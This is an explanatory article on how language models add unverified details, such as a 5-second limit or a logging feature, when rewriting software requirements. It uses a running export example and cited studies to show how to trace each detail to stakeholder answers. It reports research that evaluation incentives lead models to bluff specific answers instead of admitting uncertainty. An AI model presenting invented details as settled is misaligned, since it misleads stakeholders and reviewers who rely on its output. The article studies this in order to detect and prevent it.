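# Unverified detail in AI-rewritten requirements and how to trace it to stakeholder answers

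## Requirements, rewrites and what counts as a grounded detail

A software requirement is a statement of what a system must do or a condition it must meet. When someone asks a language model to improve a vague requirement, the model can add details that nobody has verified, such as a time limit, a file format or a whole feature. A reviewer can find these additions by checking whether each element of the new wording traces back to something that the people responsible for the system said or accepted. The check needs little more than a written record of what they said.

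A system's stakeholders are the people with a legitimate say in what it should do. The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), includes end users, buyers, maintainers, regulators and developers among them. Not every stakeholder can answer every question. A developer can speak with authority about what the database can handle, but not about how long an accountant will put up with waiting. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, describes a requirement statement as the result of transforming sources or needs into an "agreed-to obligation". An invented detail doesn't fit this description, because it comes from no source and nobody has agreed to it.

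Teams write requirements in several forms. *ReqSeek* (2026) reports that, in the formal style, the standard uses "shall" to mark something mandatory, so a model that puts "shall" in front of a guess turns it into an obligation. A user story is less formal and follows the pattern "As a …, I want … so that …", which names the user, the goal and the benefit. An acceptance criterion is a condition for judging whether the system meets a requirement, for example that an exported file opens without an error message. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. "Rewrite" here means a model's new wording of an existing requirement.

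### The nine qualities in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148

The standard defines nine characteristics of a well-formed requirement. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) summarises them and sorts them by what an assessor needs to see. The paper's web tool, also called ImReq, checks requirements against all nine and rewrites the ones that fail.

| Quality | A requirement has it when | Can an assessor judge it from the sentence alone? |
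|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | readers can interpret it in only one way | Yes |
| Singular | it states exactly one capability | Yes |
| Complete | readers need no further explanation to understand it | Yes |
| Verifiable | someone can confirm it by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test | Yes |
| Appropriate | its detail suits the thing it describes, with no needless design constraints | Yes |
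| Conforming | it follows the approved template and style | Yes |
| Correct | it accurately represents the stakeholder need behind it | No |
| Feasible | the team can build it within its technical, cost and schedule limits at acceptable risk | No |
| Necessary | removing it would leave a deficiency | No |

When a user uploads no project documents, ImReq shows Correct, Feasible and Necessary as undetermined, as it should. Even six "yes" answers may be too many, because INCOSE calls a requirement complete when it describes enough to meet the need behind it, and nobody can judge that without knowing the need.

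In the standard, requirements verification confirms that requirements are well formed, and requirements validation confirms that they define the right system "as intended by the stakeholders". A model given only the sentence can attempt verification, but it has nothing to validate the sentence against.

### The running example

A constructed example will serve from here on. A company wants an export function in its reporting software, and the original requirement reads:

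> Staff should be able to export reports quickly.

An analyst puts three questions to the stakeholder and keeps the replies, word for word, in a numbered answer log:

- Answer 1 (who?): "Only the finance team, at month end."
- Answer 2 (what format?): "Whatever opens in Excel."
- Answer 3 (how quickly?): "It mustn't hold people up. I'd have to check with Dana."

From the original and the three answers, a model produces this rewrite:

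> The system shall allow authenticated finance staff to export monthly reports as CSV within 5 seconds for up to 10,000 rows, and shall log each export.

(CSV is a plain-text format for tables.) The rewrite makes two notable additions, a figure of 5 seconds and logging. Nobody gave that figure. The stakeholder wanted to check with Dana, and the log contains no reply from Dana. Nobody mentioned logging either. Other elements, such as "authenticated", need the same scrutiny. The full analysis comes later, with the method for splitting a rewrite into elements.

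The rewrite is much better written than the original. It names the actor, and a tester could check compliance by timing the export of a 10,000-row report. A strict assessor would move the logging clause into its own requirement, because a singular requirement states one capability, and both requirements would then look fine. But if Dana replies that the exports can run overnight, the 5-second limit matches no need, and the team may spend weeks on speed that nobody in finance will notice.

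Such a requirement fails one of the nine qualities, correctness, but an assessor who has never spoken to Dana cannot see the failure and may well give full marks. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, compared the verdicts of ten OpenAI and Anthropic models with expert judgements on two sets of engineering requirements. The models almost always missed problems of necessity and correctness, the qualities that an invented detail puts at risk.

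People can make the same mistake. Inthongsuk and colleagues asked ten practitioners to rank three versions of ten requirements without knowing which was which, and the original came first in one ranking out of a hundred. But the requirements came from a public collection, so the practitioners could not know what the original stakeholders had wanted. Their rankings are good evidence that the rewrites read better, but they don't show whether the rewrites were true. The same practitioners also tried the tool on their own requirements and rated it 4.2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. That rating is more relevant, but it is an impression and not a check of each detail. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) cites research in which people trusted a text more when it took less effort to read, whether or not its content was valid.

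The rules for good requirements also encourage invention. INCOSE tells authors to avoid vague words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" and to give specific, measurable performance targets, so a rewrite has to replace "quickly" with such a target. In a hospital case in *HiddenLens* (2026), which presents a tool for finding hidden assumptions in requirements, nurses update patient status "in real time". In the rewritten version, updates appear across the system within 2 seconds, with a maximum delay of 5 seconds when the ward is busiest, and the case study labels the result verifiable and complete. Both labels would fit just as well if the figures were 20 and 50 seconds. Templates also encourage invention. A user story, for example, has a slot for the benefit, but neither the export requirement nor the three answers give one.

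Some tool builders try to prevent models from inventing details. Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues, in *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs*, describe a loop in which a model rewrites a requirement, automatic checkers flag problems and the model tries again. If a checker reports that the requirement needs a specific value, the system withholds that comment, because passing it on would force the model to make a value up. The requirement then stays vague on that point, which seems right when nobody has decided the value. ImReq is less consistent. Its assessment prompts forbid the model to introduce numbers or conditions that the original lacks, but its rewriting step can add "an observable acceptance condition where verifiability was lacking". It is hard to see where such a condition would come from if the original had none.

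### Four statuses for an element

An element is the smallest part of a rewrite that can be right or wrong on its own, such as an actor, a limit or a file format. Each element gets a status based on how it relates to the sources.

| Status | Meaning | Instance from the export example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (grounded) | A source states the element, or the element follows from what a source states | "finance staff", from Answer 1 |
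| Narrowed | A source permits the element but also permits alternatives | "CSV": Excel opens CSV files, and it opens its own XLSX files too |
| Unsupported | No source for the element exists | "shall log each export" |
| Conflicting | A source contradicts the element | A version that let the sales team export reports would contradict Answer 1 |

Hallucination is the usual term for model output that lacks a basis in the input or in fact. Research on it has long separated unsupported details from details that contradict the input. *HAD* (2025), for instance, lists "baseless information" and contradiction with the input as separate categories.

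There is less agreement on how much inference "supported" should allow. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, studied models that turn requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a system and the relations between them. They required explicit requirement text to justify every element the model commits to. When one requirement mentioned only "new patient information", the model added a date of birth and a gender, which the researchers counted as over-specific detail. They accepted a neutral placeholder such as "type TBD". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used a looser definition that does not count as a hallucination anything a reader can infer from the source.

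The looser rule suits requirements better, because stakeholders don't spell out every consequence of what they say. "Only the finance team" implies that the system must refuse the sales team, so an analyst who writes that down isn't inventing a detail. But "follows from" has to mean that the element must be true if the source is, not just that the two go together in most systems. Some cases will still be borderline. Even with the strict rule written down, two annotators working separately reached an overlap score of only about 80%, where 100% would mean that they had marked exactly the same problems.

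The 5-second limit is unsupported rather than narrowed, even though "quickly" permits 5 seconds along with many other figures. In Answer 3, the stakeholder says "I'd have to check with Dana", which leaves the choice of speed to someone else. "Whatever opens in Excel" lets whoever builds the function choose the format, so specifying CSV only narrows the answer. A narrowed element is still worth mentioning to the stakeholder, since a CSV file drops formulas and formatting, and the finance team may care about those.

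An unsupported detail can still be correct. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a model summarized a news article about a London mayoral election and added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. They argue that such additions are acceptable in a summary as long as they are factual. In their data, however, more than 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were erroneous.

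Results for requirements at first look more favorable to the model. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 people each wrote five user stories for a new programming editor and then judged a model's revisions of them. In 43% of cases, participants reported that the revision brought up something they had not stated but considered important, and they found factual or logical errors in only 7 of the 130 revisions. These results don't justify skipping the check, because participants were wishing for features in a survey and gave up nothing by accepting an extra one. It is also hard to tell whether someone has just remembered a need or has just come to like a suggestion.

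A deeper difference between the two settings is that anyone can look up the year of an election, but no reference work records how long this finance team is prepared to wait. Until Dana answers, there may be no fact to look up. If Dana accepts 5 seconds, the detail becomes confirmed, and the record should show that the model proposed it and a stakeholder accepted it.

### What can serve as a source

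A detail in a rewritten requirement is grounded if it comes from the original requirement, a recorded stakeholder answer, or a document that the stakeholders have accepted as binding, such as a contract or a security policy. In practice, the material is harder to classify. Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, worked with an IT consulting company whose analysts drew requirements from two slide presentations and a collection of meeting minutes. Minutes can count as recorded answers where they show who said what. A slide counts if the stakeholders have accepted it as binding, and otherwise it is background.

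A model's summary of such documents does not count as a source, even if every document it summarizes does. In the same study, a model first condensed the material and was instructed to leave out locations, countries and other details that the prompt classed as irrelevant. Yet the minutes were there partly to convey differences between national markets. A trace has to end in the minutes because one that stopped at the summary would not reveal the loss.

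A requirement can be legitimate even if no stakeholder voiced it, because it may come from a binding document. The standard covers derived requirements, which engineers deduce from other requirements, so each has a parent that can be named. If the company has an audit policy that requires a record of every data export, and the stakeholders accept that policy as binding, then the logging clause has a source. The reviewer has to find that policy, though, and can't assume it exists just because companies often have one.

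A model's general knowledge is about what is usual, so it cannot replace a source for a requirement, which is about what particular people want. Breaux and Singhal observe that needs stakeholders have never spoken or written down are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model is likely to do badly on the points that the written requirement leaves out.

General knowledge can even distort what a requirement does state. *Light over Heavy* (2025) reports a test on the sentence "The server shall synchronize with the backup system every 2 hours." This sets a fixed interval, but models read it as though any interval under two hours would be equally acceptable. The researchers attribute this to the general assumption that shorter times are better. The same assumption would make 5 seconds look like a safe guess for the finance team.

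Knowledge of the industry isn't enough to ground a detail either. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) reports an industrial trial in which a model inferred that stakeholders wanted to automate tasks that were already automated. The paper recommends treating inferred requirements as ideas to discuss in the next conversation with stakeholders.

Example requirements from other projects are easy to mistake for evidence of what stakeholders want. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that searches a collection of user stories and acceptance criteria from various fields and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. The reviewer can inspect these matches, which helps explain the model's output. But the researchers state that the collection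 holds examples, not authoritative documentation for the reviewer's own project. If one example came from a bank that logs every export, the reviewer could find the logging clause there word for word even though the finance team never asked for it.

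## Which details models add to requirements, how often, and why

The logging clause in the export example is a whole feature, so anyone who compares the rewrite with the answer log will probably notice it. Smaller additions are easier to miss, but even one extra word, such as "authenticated", can change who may use a function. The checklist below covers seven kinds of detail to look for in any rewrite, with examples from the export function. The example of an invented reason comes from a user-story version of the same rewrite.

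| Kind of detail | What the sources contain | What the rewrite contains |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | "quickly" | "within 5 seconds" |
| File format | "Whatever opens in Excel" | "as CSV" |
| Feature | Nothing about keeping a record | "shall log each export" |
| Actor or permission | "Only the finance team" | "authenticated finance staff" |
| Condition | Nothing about the size of reports | "for up to 10,000 rows" |
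| Reason | Nothing about the purpose | "so that auditors receive the figures on time" |
| Stronger obligation | "should be able to" | "shall allow" |

Reviewers can use the checklist to decide where to look, but not to determine whether a detail has a source. "Authenticated", for example, may follow from Answer 1, because a system can't restrict exports to the finance team without identifying who requests them.

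Numbers are the easiest additions to find, because a reviewer can search for digits. The taxonomy in *HiddenLens* gives examples of the values to expect, in which "quickly" implies a response in under 200 milliseconds with 1,000 simultaneous users, "securely" implies AES-256 encryption, and "always available" means available 99.9% of the time.

Conditions need more care because they can narrow a requirement. A speed limit that applies "for up to 10,000 rows" doesn't cover a report with 12,000, and nobody in finance agreed to that exception. Invented reasons don't specify anything to build, but they can still mislead developers, who use reasons to choose between designs. If developers believe that the exports are for auditors, they may lock the files against editing, even though accountants may want to edit them.

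The change from "should" to "shall" is the hardest to judge. Many formal specifications reserve "should" for recommendations, while in everyday speech "staff should be able to" often means that they must. "Shall" may therefore be right, but only the stakeholder can confirm it.

### How often it happens

Mircea and colleagues' study of user stories for a programming editor comes closest to measuring how often a rewrite adds detail. The 26 participants were software engineering students and professionals in Germany who used such editors. A moderator put each participant's five stories, age, gender, education and experience into a prompt for GPT-4o. The prompt required the model to act as a product owner, the person who decides what a development team should build, and to revise the stories for clarity, completeness and understandability, with detail and vocabulary suited to the participant.

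Participants then compared the 130 revisions with their originals. Most participants' typical rating was "better" for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and fit with their intent, and nobody's was below "equal". Fit with intent improved least.

Participants answered one yes/no question about important additions, which gave the 43% figure, and another about errors. Neither count would include an addition that was unimportant but not wrong, such as an extra feature the participant didn't care about, so the share of revisions with added detail is probably higher than 43%.

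The ten more experienced participants reported six of the seven errors, a rate of 12% over their 50 revisions. The other sixteen reported one error in 80 revisions (about 1%). The researchers suggest that experience made people more sensitive to mistakes. If so, the less experienced participants overlooked most of their errors, since the experienced group's rate would imply nine or ten in 80 revisions.

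This would matter for the export function because people are rarely experts in everything a requirement covers. The stakeholder who gave the three answers knows how month end works but may know little about file formats. They would quickly notice if the requirement named the wrong team, but could approve the wrong file format without noticing.

But the evidence for this is thin. Each participant judged five revisions, so as few as two people could account for all six errors. The model adapted its wording to each participant, so the experienced ones may have received more technical revisions, with more chances for error. The study has no independent count of errors to compare with the participants' reports. Participants gave their ratings just after reading a fluent new version of their own words, when errors are hard to notice. In their closing comments, they mentioned lost meaning or a shift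 of focus nine times, so the question about errors may have missed some problems.

Models seem to invent requirements less often when they have a detailed source to work from. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements for two existing programs from their source code. One was a web application for hiring drivers, built by bachelor's students, and the other was the desktop version of Mattermost, a messaging application. Doctoral students checked the results and found that 7 of 114 requirements (6.1%) were invented, meaning that the code didn't implement them. Six came from the student project (10.3% of its 58 requirements) and one from Mattermost (1.8% of 56). The researchers think that well-maintained code may give a model clearer evidence, but they warn against generalizing from seven cases.

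The true rate may be higher than 6.1%. As a control, the researchers told the model to write some requirements for which it saw no clear evidence in the code. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the evaluators marked 38 of these 41 requirements as implemented, although its summary gives a lower share, 73.8%. Korn and colleagues conclude that the model failed to follow the instruction. They may well be right, but the evaluators relied on code excerpts that another AI agent had selected as relevant. They may have been too ready to accept that a plausible excerpt matched a plausible requirement.

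Pasquale and colleagues' study, run in an IT consulting company in 2024, contains likely additions but no count of them. The company's analysts had written a story in which a "business User" runs a basic search. For the same function, GPT-4o wrote six stories with more specific search filters and with actors such as a content manager and a sales manager. These roles may have come from the company's slides, but the slides are confidential, so outsiders can't check. The researchers checked how well the models' stories covered the analysts' stories, a comparison that can find omissions. Several of the analysts' stories appeared in no model's output because the documents contained too little about them. A specification can therefore be more detailed than the analysts' version of one function and still lack another function they knew about.

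In an earlier industrial trial, described in *LLM-based agents for automating the enhancement of user story quality*, Zhang, Rayhan and colleagues (2024) used pairs of AI agents to improve stories for an app that helps Austrian Post's staff deliver parcels. One story was about connecting a mobile device to a printer, and it mentioned logging in only because a login clears the existing connections. GPT-4's version added an authentication process, which one developer said seemed out of scope. Even so, average satisfaction with this story rose from 3.33 to 4 out of 5, and seven of the twelve survey responses favored the GPT-4 versions for the project. Six participants complained about length. The models are long out of date, but the result is still a warning that people can like a rewrite overall even when it contains something that doesn't belong.

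None of these studies directly counts unsupported additions in rewritten requirements, and no newer study appears to either. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) come close in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*. They had a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract requirements from descriptions of three scenarios, such as a robot that delivers coffee. A second model compared the results with a list the researchers had written by hand and found a full or partial match for 81.8%. But partial matches include requirements with a more specific scope than those on the list, so an extracted requirement that added a time limit could count towards the 81.8%.

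Research on other kinds of text offers some indirect evidence. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports on model rewrites of claims, including rewrites in a more cautious tone. The prompts encouraged the model to preserve the meaning, and annotators considered 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals. But the annotators often disagreed about which ones were consistent. Their agreement score was 0.25, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

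It would be a mistake to combine these figures into one rate of invention.

| Study | Task | Counted out of | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mircea and colleagues | Revise user stories | 130 revisions | The people who wrote the stories | 43% added something important; 5% contained an error |
| Korn and colleagues | Write requirements from code | 114 requirements | Doctoral students with code excerpts | 6.1% not implemented |
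| Tagliaferro and colleagues | Extract requirements from descriptions | Requirements the model extracted | A language model | 81.8% matched fully or partly |
| *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* | Rewrite claims | Rewritten claims | Human annotators | 81.8% consistent with the original |

The two 81.8% figures match by coincidence and measure different things. Even the first two rows don't measure the same event, since a requirement can lack an implementation without containing a factual error, and a welcome addition isn't an error. The denominators also make the rows hard to compare. The 43% counts revisions, so a revision with four added details counts the same as a revision with one. An average across the rows would have no clear meaning, and a team that wants to know its own rate will have to count additions in its own rewrites.

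### Why models fill the gaps

Models add details partly because of what people ask them to do. Besides the rules that favor measurable wording, some quality checks treat an undecided point as a defect. Korn and colleagues gave their evaluators a list of 14 "requirements smells", meaning signs of possible poor quality. The list includes unmeasurable terms such as "sufficient", verbs such as "could" and "may", and optional parts marked by phrases such as "if possible". Stakeholders use these words when something is still undecided. A model can remove "if possible" only by making the optional part compulsory or dropping it.

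Requests for completeness in prompts add to the pressure. Pasquale and colleagues asked for detailed, complete stories that covered every possible scenario and interaction. At Austrian Post, one agent had to make sure that the acceptance criteria were measurable. Its prompt also gave it a knowledge level of 250, compared with 10 for a human requirements engineer, and included a warning that the project could fail if the results were not accurate and comprehensive. A human analyst given the same instructions would probably not answer "I don't know".

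Pasquale and colleagues removed fields such as status and assignee from the company's template because the model had no information to fill them in, but they kept the "so that" slot.

The way developers train and test models also encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into two stages. In the first, a model learns the patterns of language from a large body of text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. The researchers argue that after this stage, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The time Dana's team is willing to wait presumably doesn't appear in the training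 text at all.

In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess scores *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than saying "I don't know" however small *p* is. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Such scoring also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking for clarification, as a careful analyst would do with "quickly".

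Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right would lose 7 points on average, so the model would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

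The researchers also compare models with students who bluff in exams. Bluffs tend to be specific. For example, a student who is unsure of a date writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Similarly, a model may replace "quickly" in a requirement with "within 5 seconds".

However, the theory applies to requirements only by analogy. Its definition of an error covers only mistakes that someone can recognize from the prompt and response alone. Kalai and colleagues exclude cases that depend on hidden context, such as a user who asks about phones and means landlines. Requirements often depend on hidden context. For example, a reader cannot tell from the export requirement and its rewrite whether 5 seconds is wrong.

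Later work has mostly supported the argument about incentives. A version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and again attributes hallucination to both next-word prediction and tests that reward accuracy alone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds human raters' preferences as a cause. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and people tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The practitioners who ranked ImReq's rewrites above the originals showed a similar preference for polished wording.

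*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both these accounts and a more pessimistic result, a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That proof has little bearing on the export function, where the obstacle is that nobody has heard from Dana. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short summary of the original paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so.

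Models may nevertheless detect that information is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten fairly small open models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible opening. The researchers subtracted the score of the best opening for a reply such as "I don't know" from the score of the best opening for an answer. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Yet the answer opening still scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The parts of the network that favor answering act early, while those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

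A rewriting task probably makes this worse, because "I don't know" is a natural reply to "How fast must the export be?" but an odd one to "Improve this requirement". Unless the prompt offers a way to mark a value as undecided, the model has to either replace the vague word or leave it in place, and leaving it looks like a failure to improve the requirement.

The model probably fills in whatever is common in similar systems, since language models are built to continue a text in a likely way. *HiddenLens* illustrates how narrow the range can be. The tool suggests meanings for a vague word and lets an analyst choose one or type another. Its examples for "quickly" are 200 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds for 95% of requests, and 1 second at peak load. If Dana would be happy with exports that run overnight, all three are far stricter than necessary.

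Models can also add details to match a pattern in the surrounding text. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, found that Llama 3.1 copied peculiarities of the original style and invented more references when an argument already contained some. Similarly, if all the other requirements in a specification have response times, a model may invent one for the requirement it is rewriting.

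Common details are hard to catch because they look right to people who know the field. In *Adapt the Object to the Subject*, Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) asked 31 practitioners to describe a system they had worked on in a sentence or two, and GPT-5.5 invented requirements for each system. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they could imagine encountering each requirement in their own work, without knowing that a model had written some of them. The most likely response was "strongly agree" (about 57%) for the invented requirements and "strongly disagree" (about 36%) for real requirements from public collections. The comparison favors the model because the real requirements came from other people's projects. Even so, practitioners readily recognized their own kind of work in requirements that no stakeholder had asked for.

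Running the model several times won't necessarily help either. Pasquale and colleagues ran each model 30 times and selected the stories and components that came up most often. This is a reasonable way to filter out odd results, but a common guess can still get through. If most runs put 5 seconds into the export requirement, the figure will stay in, although Dana has never seen it.

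## How an invented detail spreads into design, code and tests

Once the 5-second limit is in the requirement, people and tools start to build on it. A hypothetical project shows how far it can spread.

The designer, who may be a person or an AI agent, measures the system and finds that it takes 40 seconds to build a CSV file of 10,000 rows when a user asks for one. The requirement allows 5 seconds, so the designer decides to prepare the files in advance. Every hour, a job will build a file for each monthly report and store it for users to download. Developers write the job, the download page, a routine that deletes old files and the access rules for the storage, and the company starts paying for extra computing. A tester creates a report with exactly 10,000 rows and downloads it in 2 seconds. Every test passes, and the product owner signs off.

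At month end, an accountant corrects a figure at 5:40 p.m. and exports the report at 5:45, but the file dates from 5:00 and contains the old figure. Someone finally asks Dana and learns that the finance team would gladly wait a few minutes for an export. A plain 40-second export with current figures would have been cheaper and better.

| Step | What the team produces | What the team checks it against | Result |
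|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A plan for hourly file preparation | The rewrite | Meets the 5-second limit |
| Code | The job, the storage and the download page | The design | Passes review |
| Load test | A 10,000-row download in 2 seconds | The rewrite | Passes |
| Sign-off | A report of passed tests | The rewrite | Approved |

Nobody checked the rewrite against the answer log, though everyone checked their own work against something else. The best chance to catch the error came when the designer measured 40 seconds. Meeting the limit would clearly take extra work, and a designer who wondered whether that work was worthwhile might have asked where the limit came from. If the first measurement had been 4 seconds, nobody would have questioned the limit, and it would have stayed in the specification until some later change made exports slower.

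### Why every test can pass

Tests derived from a specification compare the code with the specification. They can't compare the specification with what stakeholders want, because nobody has given them that information. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, express this in a formula. A developer or an AI agent keeps revising a program *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

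*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

*R* stands for the written requirements and *M* for the team's assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. The formula leaves out *I*, which is what the stakeholders want. The researchers call the difference between *R* and *I* the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and the real world the model gap. Even a mathematical proof that the program satisfies *R* under *M* would leave both gaps open.

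Both gaps contributed to the accountant's problem. The 5-second limit belongs to the requirement gap, since it was in *R* but not in *I*. The tester's report belongs to the model gap, since nobody in that test corrected a figure between the hourly run and the download. A more realistic test might have exposed the outdated figure, and the team would probably have responded by running the job every five minutes. It still would not have learned that the limit was unnecessary.

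In this framework, a model that invents a requirement widens the requirement gap. For example, an agent might silently drop duplicate refund requests although nobody asked for that. This error is harder to detect than a call to a nonexistent programming interface, which fails as soon as the code runs. Still, Krentsel and colleagues define hallucination as acting on an invented requirement while the written ones stay the same, so a check against the written text could expose it. But when a rewrite adds the invented requirement to that text, tests derived from the text will include it too.

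Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all work from the same documents. Krentsel and colleagues note that extra reviewers, human or AI, can find ordinary defects but share the same premises. Ten reviewers who have the rewrite but not the answer log can all confirm that the export meets its limit, but they can't check whether a stakeholder set that limit.

*The Specification Paradox*, a position paper by Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), describes a similar risk, in which one reading of an ambiguous requirement spreads across code, tests and documentation. The resulting software can meet its specification without solving the right problem. Sirqueira and Faciroli also recommend deriving tests from requirements to verify that software matches stakeholders' intentions, but this works only if the requirements already match those intentions.

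### Inventions at the design step

The hourly job followed logically from the invented limit, but a model can also invent new details while designing. Rahmanian and colleagues looked for such details in the reasoning a model writes before it draws a class diagram. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each of 20 modeling exercises three times, at different randomness settings, and annotated all 60 results by hand.

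One of the researchers' eleven error types is the "unsupported entity", a class with no basis in the exercise text. The description of a movie shop, for example, said only that when a movie isn't available "it is ordered", but the model added classes for suppliers and restocking orders. Both broke the researchers' evidence rule because no span of the text justified them. Another type, over-specific detail, includes the patient's invented date of birth and gender, and is the closest match to an invented time limit.

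The researchers later repeated each exercise once with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the share of each model's errors that arose at each stage.

| Where the error arose | DeepSeek-R1 (60 diagrams) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (20 diagrams) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the requirements and the reasoning | 30.9% | 56.7% |
| Within the reasoning | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| Between the reasoning and the diagram | 48.2% | 5.8% |

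Other figures in the paper allow an estimate of the number of errors behind these shares. DeepSeek-R1 made about 7.0 errors per diagram and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 5.2. Departures from the requirements, which include omissions as well as additions, rose from about 2.2 per diagram to about 3.0. Both models averaged about one over-specific detail per diagram. The newer model was therefore much better at drawing what it had planned, but apparently no better at planning only what the requirements supported. The increase in departures may be due to chance, since there were only 20 diagrams from the newer model.

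DeepSeek-R1 departed from the requirements less often when the exercise had a higher complexity score (correlation −0.375). The score counts sentences and words, so it mostly measures length. The researchers speculate that a fuller description leaves less room for unsupported guesses. If they are right, a one-line requirement such as the original export request is a particularly risky starting point.

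To reduce these errors, the researchers wrote a prompt that told models to justify every class with a quotation from the requirements and not to invent data types or quantities. They tried it with three smaller models on 13 new cases and scored each diagram for missing and incorrect elements. The average score rose by 4.0 percentage points, and the score for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 85.5% to 89.9%. Because the score combines missing and incorrect elements, it doesn't show how many invented details the prompt prevented.

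The researchers also tried a second step, in which the model compared its finished diagram with its reasoning and corrected any differences. This lowered the average score for two models and raised it for the third. A possible explanation is that the reasoning was sometimes wrong, so a diagram could match it and still be wrong. The export team's checks had the same weakness, because each compared new work with earlier work that already contained the error.

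Someone has to apply the rule about quotations before the design step, when comparing the rewrite with the original requirement and the stakeholder's answers. Applying it at the design step would not have helped the export project, because the designer could have justified the hourly job by quoting "within 5 seconds" from the requirement.

DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a phrase from the exercise just before making a decision that the phrase didn't support. In one case, it quoted a sentence saying that a project creates, uses and updates work products, then drew the requirements and the system as parts that could not exist without the project. The sentence doesn't imply that dependence. Reviewers therefore need to check what the quoted words mean as well as whether they appear in the source.

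Practitioners surveyed in *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) listed hallucinated content irrelevant to the requirements as one of six main limitations of using language models for design.

### From design to code and tests

*From What to How* (2026) found that models frequently failed to follow a design they had been given. One model changed which classes inherited from which, and in another case the code used a different name for an operation. An invented detail could therefore disappear by accident when a model turns the design into code. Generated code can also introduce new ones. *RealBench* (2026), a test of how well models write whole software projects, found that generated code may include unnecessary features while lacking required ones. A number such as 5 seconds probably survives better than a class structure, because a model can copy it from the requirement into a test.

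There is better evidence on how errors pass from code to tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five models wrote solutions to exercises from three standard collections. The researchers kept solutions that gave some wrong answers but failed no more than half of the reference tests. The same models then wrote tests, either in the session containing the faulty code or in a new session with only the task description. A test counted as catching a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

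Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught about 25%. Giving a model the description as well as the code barely improved its tests, which suggests that it relied mainly on the code. Prompts that asked models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't remove the disadvantage. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the larger set caught fewer faults.

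The experiment shows that a mistake in one piece of work can weaken the next, but it started from faulty code and a correct description, whereas an invented requirement makes the description itself wrong. A model that wrote tests for the export function in a new session would still test for the 5-second figure, because the figure is in the rewrite. To catch the invention, the tester needs to work from the original requirement and the answer log instead of the rewrite. Neither gives a speed, so the tester would have to ask Dana.

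Research on generating tests directly from requirements has given little attention to invented content. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) surveys 26 studies and rates eight representative ones on six criteria. It rates control of hallucination as low in four of the eight, medium in two and high in two. The four rated low relied on a language model alone, while the others tied the tests to something outside the model, such as formal rules or retrieved project documents.

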